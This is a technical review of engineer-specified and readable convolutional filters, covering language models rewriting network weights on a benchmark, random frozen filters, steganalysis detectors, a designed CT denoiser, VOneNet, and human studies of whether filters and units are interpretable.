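An engineer may also want to change existing filters without retraining the network, for example by shrinking 3×5 filters to 3×3 because new hardware supports only that size. This is a version of the recalculation test, and language models have now attempted it on learned filters.

The task comes from WEBench, a benchmark for testing operations on weights that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) built in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*. GPT-6 Astra received a classifier of 20 cat and dog breeds and had to replace its 32 first-layer filters, each three pixels high and five wide, with 3×3 filters. It could write programs to analyse the weights and run the network up to 50 times, but it couldn't train anything and saw no photographs. The benchmark measured how often the altered network gave the same answer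 as the original on 1,848 photographs.

Astra assumed a statistical model of natural photographs, chose the small filter whose output would be closest to the large filter's under that model, and rescaled it to the original strength. A single row shows why this is better than cutting off the ends. Suppose the filter is (1, 2, −6, 2, 1), which ignores uniform brightness, and that the best guess for a pixel beyond the new border is 0.9 times its inner neighbour. Each outer weight of 1 then adds 0.9 to the weight beside it:

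```
original              1    2   -6    2    1     sum  0
ends cut off               2   -6    2          sum -2
ends estimated             2.9 -6    2.9        sum -0.2
```

The cropped filter has become partly a brightness detector, while the estimated one still mostly ignores brightness.

On average, the networks with resized filters agreed with the originals on 79–80% of the photographs. All ten attempts passed when the minimum required agreement was 55% or 65%, with a statistical margin. Eight passed at 75%, and five passed at 78%. Agreement was 6.6 points lower on breeds that the classifier had never been trained on.

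A harder version required filters with a single row of five pixels, and only one of Astra's eight attempts passed. Such a filter can't compare a pixel with the one above it, so the first layer can no longer detect horizontal edges. The program from the successful attempt also passed on three of the other networks without changes, and a 29-line procedure known to the researchers passed on six of the eight networks. Astra therefore failed on some networks where the task was feasible. In both versions, Astra almost never ran the altered network before submitting it.

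Another task in the benchmark shows how much information a first layer can contain. The task deletes between three and seven of the 12 colour values in every 2×2 block of pixels, and Astra has to adapt the filters so that the classifier still works. To estimate the missing values well, Astra needs to know how the colours vary together. It again has no photographs, but the network stores the variance of each first-layer filter's output over the training images for use in a normalisation step.

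With two pixels and three filters, the calculation is short. If the filters output x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂, and the stored variances are 4, 4 and 14, then

14 = 4 + 4 + 2 · covariance

so the covariance is 3. If x₂ is missing, the best linear estimate is three quarters of x₁ (measured from the averages). A filter that computed x₁ + x₂ can compute 1.75 · x₁ instead, plus a constant. The real network has 96 filters, which give 96 equations for 78 unknowns. Astra solved them and passed 49 of 50 attempts.

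An engineer can follow both methods step by step, even when the filters have no obvious names. A filter can therefore pass one of the earlier tests and fail another, because someone can recalculate it for a new requirement without being able to say what it detects. But both tasks required preserving the network's existing answers, and neither method shows how to make a cat detector respond to foxes.

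Across the benchmark, Astra passed 83% of 1,461 scored attempts, including all 448 in which the weights alone determined the answer. Nearly all the failures involved learned weights, and 228 of the 243 also depended on how the network behaved on real data that Astra couldn't see. In the failures that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani examined, Astra had relied on an assumption without checking it properly. They also gave 30 of its worst attempts to newer or competing models. Of the 15 that involved unseen photographs, Astra had passed one and its successor, Astra 6.2, passed 14. Some of that gain is to be expected because they selected cases that Astra had done badly on, but models are evidently improving quickly at these tasks.

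### When training refines a written network

Narwaria's second step would be to improve the written weights through ordinary training. Lindholz and colleagues didn't test whether this works, but Lehmann (2026) did, for networks that play games, in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*.

Lehmann gave language models the source code of 20 unpublished families of games, without the levels held back for testing. The models had to write the 57,289 weights of a convolutional network that would play those levels. With feedback on practice levels, the networks Astra wrote solved 56% of the test episodes. A network with the same architecture, trained on the practice levels, solved at most 11%, but it did not have access to the games' rules as the language models did.

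The written filters were unusually readable. About 97% of the weights were exactly zero, and most of the others were small whole numbers or powers of two. Most of the first-layer channels that used colour treated many colours alike, so changing the games' colours hardly affected the networks. In a trained first layer, by contrast, channels applied a different filter to each of the 16 colours. Lehmann also predicted the effects of removing particular components from five networks, and 14 of the 17 predictions were correct. In one case, removing the channels that a model had described as a flood fill, which spreads outwards from a point, reduced the success rate from 97% to zero.

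Lehmann then tried to improve 18 of the written networks with PPO. The table shows how many test episodes the networks solved after different changes to their weights. The noise is relative to the typical size of each layer's weights.

| Change to the weights | Test episodes solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 51 |
| Random noise of one part in ten million | 31 |
| Random noise of one part in ten thousand | 5 |
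| PPO, first checkpoint | 4 |
| Random change as large as PPO's | 6 |

PPO changed the weights by only about one part in ten thousand before the first checkpoint, but this removed most of the networks' success. A random change of the same size was about as harmful, so the problem wasn't what PPO had learned. Further training didn't repair the damage. A method that took smaller steps did less harm, but those networks still ended at 22–25%.

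Lehmann also asked for weights that could withstand noise. Two of the three models wrote networks that tolerated about 10,000 times as much noise, but PPO's first update on these networks was 10 to 100 times larger, and they failed too.

This is a serious warning for Narwaria's second step, but it may not apply to most engineer-specified filters. Changing every weight of a Sobel filter by one part in ten thousand would change its response of 160 by at most 0.024. The game networks are much more sensitive to small changes in their weights, probably because they work like logic circuits and apply one block of layers 128 times per move, so a tiny unwanted weight can have a large effect by the end. The evidence also comes mostly from three or four game families. When Linse and colleagues trained their edge and line filters after specifying them, accuracy on the flowers barely changed.

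An engineer who can write down the rules may not need a network. In Lehmann's study, the same language models also wrote ordinary Python programs for the games, and the four strongest models' programs solved 97–100% of the test episodes. Ok and Lee (2026) found something similar in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* when they let language models choose their own design for answering science questions. The models wrote tables with one fact per row, and deleting a row changed only about one answer out of 3,530. Trained language models were still much more accurate than these tables.

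A safer way to combine specification with training is to freeze the specified part. In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, Kim had a language model write a program that fills large tables with statistics about a body of text. The tables make up 97% of the new model's stored data and stay frozen while a smaller network learns to use them. The network reached a perplexity of 46.4 with the tables, compared with 52.1 for a network of matching size without them (lower is better). This is about the gain expected from making the network 1.5 times larger. Networks with fixed filters and learned pointwise mixing take the same approach.

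## What accuracy is lost or gained when filters are specified

PFNet18, the ExplainFix networks and the later scattering networks all used filters that training never changed, and all came close to or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary networks. This may be because their designers chose good filters, or because the choice of filters hardly matters as long as the rest of the network can learn. Testing random filters helps to separate these explanations, because nobody designed them.

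### Random filters as a control

Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *Rethinking 1×1 Convolutions*, gave standard image networks random spatial filters, froze them, and trained everything else. ResNet-50, ResNet-101, a wide ResNet-50 and MobileNet v2 lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with ordinary training, while the smaller ResNets lost at least 16. Unlike the smaller ResNets, the other four networks have pointwise mixing after their spatial filters throughout.

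ImageNet showed the same pattern. The table gives accuracy in percent, from one run of each network.

| Network | Pointwise mixing in every block | Frozen random filters | Learned filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | no | 36.5 | 71.9 |
| ResNet-50 | yes | 74.5 | 79.5 |
| ResNeXt-50 | yes | 76.6 | 79.8 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | yes | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| MobileNet v2 | yes | 66.3 | 71.7 |
| MobileNet v3 | yes | 68.4 | 76.6 |

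Pointwise mixing makes such a difference because it can combine fixed filters into new ones, as it would in PFNet18 without the ReLU. Suppose a layer has the random filters (0.1, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.1), which both smooth the signal. If the mixing weights are −3 and 4, the result is

−3·(0.1, 0.3) + 4·(0.2, 0.1) = (0.5, −0.5)

This is the difference filter, which blocks constant signals. Training has produced it without changing either of the random filters.

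Two filters are enough here because the new filter has only two weights. A 3×3 filter over c channels has 9c weights, so a layer needs 9c independent random filters to build every possible one.

Gavrikov and Keuper tested the effect of adding spatial filters to a 20-layer ResNet in which pointwise mixing follows every convolution. They multiplied the number of spatial filters in each layer by an expansion factor and kept the number of output channels the same. On CIFAR-10, the network with frozen random filters matched the accuracy of the learned one at a factor of about 8. This is close to the factor of 9 that, in a layer with c input and c output channels, supplies exactly the 9c random filters needed to combine into any filter. The two factors can be compared only roughly, because the researchers raised the expansion factor in large steps.

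At a factor of 128, the frozen network was slightly more accurate than the one with learned filters (91.9% compared with 91.4%) and had 4.2 million weights to train instead of 38.4 million. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that frozen filters reduce overfitting by limiting the patterns a network can learn. But with that many random filters, the frozen network can form any filter that the other network can, so any limit must be on what training tends to find.

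The particular random numbers didn't matter much either. Accuracy was 91.6% when every layer used a single set of random weights, and 91.9% when that set was cut to a sixteenth of its size and repeated.

Larger filters are harder to build from random ones. A 9×9 filter has 81 weights per channel, and the accuracy gap between frozen and learned filters grew with filter size. Expansion eventually closed the gap for 5×5 and 7×7 filters, but not for 9×9 filters at the factors tested. Another obstacle, according to Gavrikov and Keuper, is that the weights of large learned filters vary most near the centre, while those of random filter mixtures vary equally everywhere.

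Widening the network also narrowed the accuracy gap between frozen random filters and learned ones, even without any expansion. Adding layers did too, but the frozen filters matched the learned ones only at about 260 layers. The number of weights doesn't explain the effect of width, because a wider layer has more random filters but needs proportionally more of them to form every possible filter. Wide networks presumably do well without being able to form them all.

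These experimental networks have no operations between the filters and the mixing, whereas practical networks usually have a ReLU and batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to a standard mean and variance. At an expansion factor of 64, accuracy was 91.7% with frozen filters and 91.2% with learned ones. When Gavrikov and Keuper added both operations, accuracy rose to 93.3% with frozen filters and 94.7% with learned ones. The advantage of frozen filters may therefore be specific to the simplified design.

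A network with designed filters can therefore come within a few points of an ordinary one even if the design contributed nothing. To show that the design mattered, researchers need to compare the designed filters with random ones in the same network. Linse and colleagues did this, and their edge and line filters beat random ones by nearly 7 points on the flowers. In audio, *Sound texture synthesis using RI spectrograms* (2019) reports that random filters gave sounds of similar quality to trained ones, provided there were enough filters of various shapes.

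### Steganalysis, where researchers tried both

Steganalysis is the detection of data hidden in images. Someone who hides a message typically changes some pixels by one brightness level. At 0.4 bits per pixel, a 256×256 image can carry about 3,300 bytes this way, and the changes are much weaker than the image content.

Engineers know how to design filters that suppress a picture's content and keep small changes to it. *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (2026) uses a simple one, the KB filter.

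```
KB filter (divide by 4)    smooth patch       centre raised by 1

-1   2  -1                 100 102 104        100 102 104
 2  -4   2                 103 105 107        103 106 107
-1   2  -1                 106 108 110        106 108 110

output                          0                 -1
```

The filter gives zero wherever brightness rises steadily, so the altered pixel stands out even though nobody would see it in the picture.

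Early researchers thought that networks needed an engineer-specified filter. *Improving Blind Steganalysis in Spatial Domain using a Criterion* (2016) cites Pibre and colleagues' suggestion that such a filter was mandatory. *Efficient feature learning and multi-size image steganalysis based on CNN* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which a network with random starting weights usually failed to converge.

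By 2018, several detectors of hidden data began with 30 high-pass filters from the Spatial Rich Model (SRM), a detection method that engineers had designed by hand. Zhang and colleagues trained their network, Zhu-Net, once with the SRM filters fixed and once starting from those filters but letting training change them. The table gives error rates in percent for two methods of hiding data, WOW and S-UNIWARD, at 0.2 and 0.4 bits per pixel, where guessing would give 50. The first two rows come from *Yedrouj-Net* (2018).

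| Network and first-layer filters | WOW, 0.2 | WOW, 0.4 | S-UNIWARD, 0.2 | S-UNIWARD, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu-Net, 1 fixed filter | 32.4 | 20.7 | 39.1 | 27.2 |
| Yedroudj-Net, 30 fixed filters | 27.8 | 14.1 | 36.7 | 22.8 |
| Zhu-Net, 30 fixed filters | 24.3 | 13.0 | 32.4 | 16.9 |
| Zhu-Net, 30 filters, then trained | 23.3 | 11.8 | 28.5 | 15.3 |

Fixing the filters lowered Zhu-Net's accuracy by 1 to 4 points, a noticeable loss given that the first layer has only 350 weights. The other differences between Yedroudj-Net and Zhu-Net had a larger effect in three of the four columns, although those figures come from separate papers.

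In September 2018, *Deep Residual Network for Steganalysis of Digital Images* introduced SRNet, which learns all its filters. Its designers wanted to minimise hand-designed elements, including fixed and constrained filters. SRNet doesn't shrink the image in its early layers, because the averaging involved would weaken the hidden signal.

SRNet showed that a network could do without the high-pass filters, but it is less clear that this improved accuracy. According to *Pytorch implementation of SRNet*, an unofficial version of the code, the original paper reported 89.77% accuracy on S-UNIWARD at 0.4 bits per pixel. That error of 10.2% is lower than Zhu-Net's 15.3%, but the two aren't directly comparable because SRNet also trained on a second collection of photographs. Chaumont (2019), in *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018*, cites a later comparison under the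 usual protocol in which Zhu-Net, which starts from an engineer's filters and then adjusts them, was 1% to 4% better than SRNet. The two networks differ in many other ways, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the filters.

SRNet also needs more data. Chaumont says it requires more than 15,000 pairs of original and altered images. With only 4,000 pairs, fixed high-pass filters are probably necessary for good performance, and they make training converge faster.

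Later detectors haven't settled whether specifying filters helps or hurts accuracy. *Multi-Contextual Design of Convolutional Neural Network for Steganalysis* (2021) notes that most methods still used fixed high-pass filters. *Green Steganalyzer* (2023) ranks SRNet among the most powerful detectors but criticises its size and the computation it needs, and says the newer GBRAS-Net performs well and is fairly small. GBRAS-Net returned to a bank of preprocessing filters, and its designers report that it beat recent work in every experimental setting.

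*Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models* (2025) still describes high-pass filters or similar residual layers as the usual first step. *PENet+* (2026) uses data to choose among specified filters. It ranks 30 SRM filters and 32 Gabor filters statistically and keeps a small subset, and an engineer can still say what each chosen filter does.

### A designed denoiser against learned ones

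*Human-Designed Filters May Outperform Machine-Learned Filters* (Zeng, 2022) compares the two kinds of filter on a medical imaging task. A CT scanner measures how much radiation passes through the body from many angles, and a computer turns these measurements, called a sinogram, into an image. Zeng simulated sinograms with 360 angles and 64 detector readings per angle, added noise, and tried to remove it.

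The designed filter borrows the layout of a small neural network:

g = [σ(f ∗ h₁) − σ(f ∗ h₂)] ∗ h₁

where f is the noisy input, h₁ a low-pass filter, h₂ a high-pass filter and σ the ReLU. The high-pass channel finds bright specks, and the filter subtracts them from the smoothed signal before smoothing again. A one-dimensional version, with h₁ = (1, 2, 1)/4 and h₂ = (−1, 2, −1)/4, shows the effect on a speck of height 6.

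```
input                   10    10    16    10    10
low-pass, ReLU                11.5  13    11.5
high-pass, ReLU                0     3     0
difference                    11.5  10    11.5
smoothed again                      10.75
```

Smoothing twice without the subtraction would leave 12.25 in the centre, so the extra channel removes most of what remained of the speck. The channel doesn't help with dark specks. If the middle value is 4 instead of 16, the designed filter gives 7, while smoothing twice gives 7.75, which is closer to the correct 10.

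Zeng's filter has one adjustable number, which Zeng set to 0.1. The learned networks had two layers of 3×3 filters and trained on 1,000 sinograms. The table gives the mean squared error on ten new test objects.

| Filter | Adjustable numbers | Error (×10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Designed, 2 channels | 1 | 1.04 |
| Learned, 2 channels | 36 | 1.42 |
| Learned, 4 channels | 72 | 1.09 |
| Learned, 5 channels | 90 | 0.54 |
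| Learned, 9 channels | 162 | 0.41 |

(Zeng lists 18 weights for the two-channel network, but the other rows have 18 per channel, so 36 must be right.)

The designed filter has lower error than the learned network with the same number of channels, which is the comparison behind the paper's title. With five channels, though, the learned network has about half the designed filter's error and is still very small, at 90 weights. Zeng calls the experiment a toy example and warns that the result may not hold more generally.

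The two-channel result may also be due more to training than to design. If h₁ and h₂ are no larger than 3×3, the learned network could reproduce Zeng's filter exactly by using h₁ and h₂ in its first layer and h₁ and −h₁ in its second. Then either training failed to find weights that good, or it found weights that suited the training objects better than the test objects, which had small dots that the training objects lacked.

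### Choosing a filter's shape and learning its weights

An engineer can also specify which positions a filter covers and leave the weights to training. Most image networks use small square filters, which suit photographs because each pixel most resembles its immediate neighbours. In other data, such as spectrograms, distant pixels can also be closely related. A spectrogram plots sound with time running across and frequency running up, and a hummingbird's wingbeats appear in it as regularly spaced, nearly horizontal lines about 25 Hz apart.

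Li, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Filter Shaping for Convolutional Neural Networks*, work out the shape from the data. They shift every spectrogram by an offset k and measure how well it matches the original:

C(k) = Σ cov(X shifted by k, X) / Σ cov(X, X)

where the sums run over all the spectrograms X. They then use the lasso, a type of regression that sets most of its coefficients to zero, to pick the few positions that best reproduce this pattern. They discard the lasso's weights and keep only the positions. Repeating the procedure gives a shape for each later layer.

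For wingbeats, the filters had at most 13 positions. Those in the first four layers mostly ran along the lines, and those in the last four reached across several. Li and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer such shapes. The more the values under a filter differ, the weaker the guarantee that a network won't fit noise in its training data.

They tested the shapes on three small datasets, with the weights learned in every case.

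- For hummingbird wingbeats (434 recordings of 16 species), the custom shapes were clearly more accurate than 3×3, 3×5 or 5×5 filters. Their lead over 3×3 filters widened when the researchers halved the training data.
- For birdsong (122 segments from 14 species), they were about 5% more accurate than 3×3 filters.
- For DNA, the task was to tell whether a genetic variant affects gene regulation, with 4,300 labelled examples. The gain was only 0.8%, and only the first layer's shape differed much from the standard one.

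A network with 5×5 filters could in principle learn a sparse shape by itself, so Li and colleagues trained one with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. It did worse than networks with custom shapes on wingbeats, and the penalty reduced accuracy on birdsong. There may have been too little data to learn both the shape and the weights.

Choosing these shapes required no knowledge of birds, so they are only partly an engineer's specification. Other audio researchers rely more on knowledge of the subject. *Timbre Analysis of Music Audio Signals with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) recommends shapes that can cover a complete musical pattern, partly because a person can then inspect the pattern in a single filter. *A Simple Fusion of Deep and Shallow Learning for Acoustic Scene Classification* (2018) found that, with about the same number of weights, accuracy rose up to a point as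 the first layer used a greater variety of filter shapes.

### Filters copied from the visual cortex

The comparisons so far measure accuracy on images or sounds similar to the training data. VOneNet, which Dapello and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses fixed filters to make networks more robust to altered images.

The network's first stage imitates V1, the first area of the cerebral cortex to process what the eyes see. According to *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), it consists of Gabor filters whose orientations, frequencies and sizes are drawn at random from distributions measured in real neurons. Half of its 512 channels imitate simple cells and half imitate complex cells, which are less sensitive to a pattern's exact position. The stage then adds noise that resembles the variability of neurons, and an ordinary trained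 network processes the output.

*Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), a survey, reports a remarkable improvement in robustness to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to make a network fail. Removing the high-frequency Gabor filters made the network more robust to blur but less robust to attackers who know all its weights. To address this trade-off, other researchers built an ensemble of V1 stages, each suited to a particular kind of attack or damage.

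The original design also adds noise, so its robustness can't be credited to the filters alone. Frozen filters may also help whether or not they resemble neurons. Gavrikov and Keuper used random frozen filters, and when they let an attacker change each pixel by up to 1/255, expansion affected accuracy similarly to how it had without an attack.

*Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) takes the opposite view. It tests networks on 15 kinds of image damage, such as blur, at five levels of severity. The 2024 paper adds a model of the stages between the eye and the cortex and reports a further gain in robustness.

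In the 2024 paper, having a formula for the filters also made it possible to calculate new ones directly for smaller images, whereas learned filters would have needed retraining. VOneNet was designed for images 224 pixels wide, which it treats as covering 8 degrees of the visual field. To use 64-pixel images, the researchers changed this to 2 degrees and limited the frequencies to between 0.5 and 11.3 cycles per degree. At 32 pixels per degree, these limits correspond to waves that repeat every 64 pixels and every 2.8 pixels.

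### When specified filters help or hurt

Specified filters help most when data is scarce, but there is no single amount at which learning overtakes them. In the medical experiment by Lindholz and colleagues, training on 256 labelled images was enough to beat filters written by a language model. SRNet, which detects hidden messages in images, needs more than 15,000 pairs of images. Much of the difference is probably because a hidden message is far weaker than the picture around it, while an organ in a CT image is easy to see. Chaumont estimates that steganalysis networks would need more than a million images before additional ones stopped helping.

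The effect on accuracy also depends on how much engineers know about the signal. In steganalysis, they know that the picture is mostly smooth and the message isn't, which directly suggests a high-pass filter. Even there, training improved on the weights they chose. Engineers rarely have comparable knowledge about deeper layers, where filters act on learned channels. *Frequency response compensation to optimize pretrained deep learning models*, a study of lung nodules, reviews medical networks with wavelet, Gabor and other structured filters and concludes that prior knowledge about frequencies can complement learned filters. It warns against ranking the methods by their published scores, because the studies used different data and different definitions of malignancy.

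In a wide network with pointwise mixing, a poor choice of filters does little harm, and a good one may bring little benefit, because the mixing can build better filters from those it is given. Zeng's design was competitive only with networks of up to four channels. The choice of filters therefore matters most to engineers who build small networks for cheap devices. Freezing the filters is unlikely to save them much memory, though, because most of the weights in small networks such as MobileNet are in the pointwise layers.

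Specified filters don't reliably keep a network accurate when the data it is used on differs from its training data. Steganalysts call this problem *cover-source mismatch* when the photographs come from different cameras or have been edited differently. Chaumont reports that neither neural networks nor older hand-designed detectors can handle it. A high-pass filter can even amplify the difference, because sharpening or noise removal changes the same relations between neighbouring pixels that a hidden message does.

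*Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* makes use of this sensitivity. It applies the KB filter to photographs to measure the traces that editing has left, and it imitates the editing itself with a constrained filter:

```
b  c  b
c  a  c        a + 4(b + c) = 1
b  c  b
```

With this constraint, the filter leaves uniform areas unchanged, and only b and c have to be found. If both are 1/9, the filter is a plain blur. If b is 0 and c is −1/4, then a is 2 and the filter sharpens the image.

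## Whether readable filters make decisions explainable

PFNet18, the network with sixteen fixed edge and line filters, has layers with 256 input and 256 output channels. The filters in such a layer contain 16 × 9 = 144 numbers, all of which an engineer can read before training starts. The pointwise mixing that follows has 256 × 256 = 65,536 weights, all learned. Because all the layers share the same sixteen filters, the whole network has about 10,000 learned numbers for each of those 144.

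The main objection to the claim that readable filters make a network's decisions explainable is that two networks can have identical filters and give opposite answers. In Linse's toy network for counting dashes, the mixing weights are +1 for horizontal lines and −1 for vertical ones. If we swap these weights, the network gets every image wrong, although its two line filters are unchanged.

The objection also applies to readable learned filters. Depthwise filters make up only about 1% of the weights in the tiny ConvNeXt V2. Part-specific filters, like those of Zhang and colleagues, can show that the network found a cat's head, but not how much the head contributed to the answer.

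A single mixing layer is fairly easy to follow. For one position in one image, an engineer can multiply each of the 256 channel values by its weight and list the contributions, which add up exactly to the output. But each channel value comes from another sum of 256 contributions in the layer before, followed by a filter and a ReLU. Across three layers of mixing, 256³ (about 17 million) paths lead to the output.

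In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) distinguish post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training, from explanations that a network's own structure provides along with its answer. They warn that even with an explicit structure, the values inside a network may reflect accidental correlations or depend on several features at once unless further constraints are added.

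### Making the rest of the network readable

One way to make decisions explainable is to use very few layers. A person can check by hand the one-layer medical classifiers that language models wrote for Lindholz and colleagues, though some were still wrong. A single layer also can't build features out of other features, as networks for photographs seem to need to do.

Another option is to make the mixing sparse. If each output channel took input from only four others, the layer would have 1,024 mixing weights instead of 65,536, and there would be 64 paths to trace from an output back through three layers instead of 17 million. Ji and colleagues describe two ways to make the contributions to a network's output sparse. Training can limit the total size of the coefficients, which drives many of them to zero, or it can keep exactly K features and drop the rest.

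There is some evidence that sparsity helps. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that a sparsity loss made networks more interpretable overall, according to automated measures that the researchers had compared with human judgements. But this result is about how clear individual concepts are, and a person could still need thousands of concepts to follow a decision. The fixed-filter networks described earlier didn't use sparse mixing weights.

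The most thorough reply is to constrain everything that training can change.

### A network made only of patterns

*A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors* (Pinto and Paquette, 2025) constrains a neural network to make it interpretable. The network detects students who "game" a tutoring system by guessing repeatedly or clicking through the hints to get the answer instead of working on the problem.

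Paquette and others had studied the same behaviour in 2014 by asking an expert to think aloud while judging sequences of student actions. They turned the expert's reasoning into 13 patterns. One of them looks like this as a filter, with a column for each action:

```
                             action 1   action 2   action 3

asks for help                    1          0          0
looks for the last hint          1          0          0
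gives a wrong answer             0          1          1
answer like the previous one     0          0          1
```

A 1 means that the feature must be present, and a 0 means that it doesn't matter. Pinto and Paquette wanted training to find filters of this form by itself. They added four penalties to the loss:

- Each weight w should be close to 0 or 1. The penalty is |w² − w|, which is zero at both values and 0.25 halfway between them.
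- Each action should have few 1s, so that a person has less to read.
- Each action should have at most one type of submission (a request for help, a correct answer or a wrong one).
- No action should combine features that can't occur together, such as looking for a hint and repeating an answer.

They also replaced the learned mixing with a layer that divides each filter's best match by the sum of that filter's weights. A student who does everything in the pattern above scores 5/5 = 1. If the last answer isn't similar to the one before, the score is 4/5 = 0.8. A steep S-shaped function then turns scores below about 0.99 into nearly zero. The final output is close to the largest result, so one complete match is enough to flag a student. The trained network is therefore equivalent to a list of patterns, and the filters are its only learned parameters.

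These restrictions made training difficult. The gradients eventually vanished, probably because the steep function is almost flat for any filter that doesn't match completely, so small changes to the weights barely change the loss. Pinto and Paquette got around this by restarting training 50 times. Each round had 2,048 filters, and after it they gave new random weights to those that were empty or mostly wrong.

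| Stage | Filters left |
|---|---|
| Saved over 50 rounds | 102,400 |
| More than 30% of flags correct | 25,981 |
| Without duplicates | 1,359 |
| Without special cases of more general filters | 210 |
| Used in the final network | 132 |

Many of the duplicates were filters that had survived from one round to the next. Even so, Pinto and Paquette were surprised to get only 210 usable patterns, and they suspect the constraints were too tight.

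### Accuracy against the expert's patterns

The data came from 59 students who used an algebra tutor for a school year. An expert had labelled 10,397 sequences of their actions, 708 of them as gaming. Pinto and Paquette used the sequences with exactly five actions and kept 2,170 of them for testing.

The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the expert's labels beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Precision is the share of flags that were correct, and recall is the share of gaming that the model detected.

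| Model | Kappa | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 expert patterns | 0.330 | 0.307 | 0.528 |
| Constrained network, 132 patterns | 0.319 | 0.324 | 0.422 |
| Earlier machine-learning model | 0.218 | – | – |
| Later model using features from the expert | 0.376 | – | – |

The constrained network performed nearly as well as the expert's patterns, though the expert figures may include sequences of other lengths. The best of the four was an ordinary machine-learning model given features based on the expert's reasoning, so the constraints somewhat reduced accuracy.

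None of these models detects gaming very well. About 130 of the test sequences (6%) were gaming. The constrained network found about 55 of them but flagged about 170 sequences in all, so two thirds of its flags were wrong. A model that never flagged anyone would have been right about 94% of the time, compared with 90.9% for the constrained network, so kappa is a better measure here than accuracy.

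Pinto and Paquette conclude from the test results that the network didn't overfit. That is hard to reconcile with the drop in its kappa from 0.541 on the training data to 0.319 on the test data. The kappa for the expert's patterns fell only from 0.430 to 0.330.

### Whether 132 patterns are an explanation

When the network flags a student, the matching pattern explains why. This explanation is exact because the complete match caused the flag. A program can turn the pattern into a sentence, such as "The student looked for the last hint, guessed wrongly, and then repeated an earlier answer without reading the error message."

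The network's patterns are long, though, with 12 conditions on average, while the expert's have about five. To understand the whole network, a person would have to read 132 patterns with roughly 1,600 conditions, compared with 13 patterns and about 65 conditions for the expert model. The network also didn't rediscover any of the expert's patterns, and turning one of its filters into an expert pattern would take 13.5 changes on average. Pinto and Paquette leave open how well the filters would work as explanations, and say that strong claims would need tests on people.

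Pinto later ran such a test for a doctoral dissertation, *Designing and evaluating a fully interpretable neural network for learner behavior detection* (2025). In *forward simulation*, people predict a model's output from its explanation, and in *counterfactual simulation* they say how to change the input so that the output changes. Pinto reports that education researchers could do both accurately, whether or not they knew about machine learning. An expert who reviewed the learned patterns judged most of them valid signs of gaming, although the earlier expert model didn't include them.

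This is the most direct evidence that readable filters can make decisions explainable, but the case is a favourable one, because someone who has the pattern can predict the output mostly by checking whether every condition is met. We can't tell from this result whether the researchers would have done any worse with another kind of network and a post hoc explanation. The approval of most patterns is also only one expert's opinion, and the network's flags are usually wrong.

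The method also depends on inputs that already have names. For example, people defined the feature "looks for the last hint" before training, after interviewing an expert. A photograph has only pixels, which would almost never match a pattern exactly.

### What people can predict about a unit

Most tests of image networks with human participants have examined single units rather than whole decisions. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the largest of the early tests, with more than 1,900 participants, 767 units and nine networks. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new images activated it more, so guessing would be right half the time.

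Participants were right about 80% of the time when the examples were photographs, and less often when they were synthetic images designed to activate the unit. Units in the newest networks were no easier to predict than those in GoogLeNet, the 2014 network (also called InceptionV1) in which Cammarata and colleagues found the curve detectors. In most of the networks, units in late layers were about as predictable as those in early ones.

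The 80% is for the easiest version of the task, in which the new images were those that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. This matters for explaining decisions because ordinary images usually don't produce extreme activations.

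Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants images rather than weights, so the study tests whether people can name a unit from its behaviour. They left out the very first convolutional layers because people can interpret those more directly by looking at the filters.

Researchers have since found problems with both the units and the task. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) asked 481 people to do a similar task on two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. Some saw images that activated a single channel. Others saw images that activated a combination of channels, found by factorising the layer's activations into a small set of recurring patterns. People recognised the combinations more reliably, and the advantage grew in deeper layers.

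The comparison may favour the combinations somewhat. For each channel, the researchers extracted ten patterns from the images that activated it most and tested the most common one, but they judged the channel itself on everything it responded to. Still, if mixtures of channels are the most readable part of a deep layer, reading filters one at a time is the wrong way to explain what the layer does. Cammarata's defence of single neurons supports the opposite conclusion, but it relies on architectures that differ from these two.

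The same group then tested the task itself. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which contain almost no information about the unit. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, but people were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, because they could often rule out the wrong image by working out what the unit did not respond to. Zimmermann and colleagues had measured 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Those scores are 23 and about 26 points above the new baselines, so the transformer ranks higher once the baselines are subtracted.

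Colin and colleagues designed tasks that participants couldn't solve by eliminating a wrong image. Participants either clicked where they thought a feature was active in a new image or described the feature in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers, and 377 people passed the quality checks. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median score for clicking ranged from 71 to 86. The highest-scoring network was an ordinary one trained on labelled photographs, and newer general-purpose networks of the same size scored lower.

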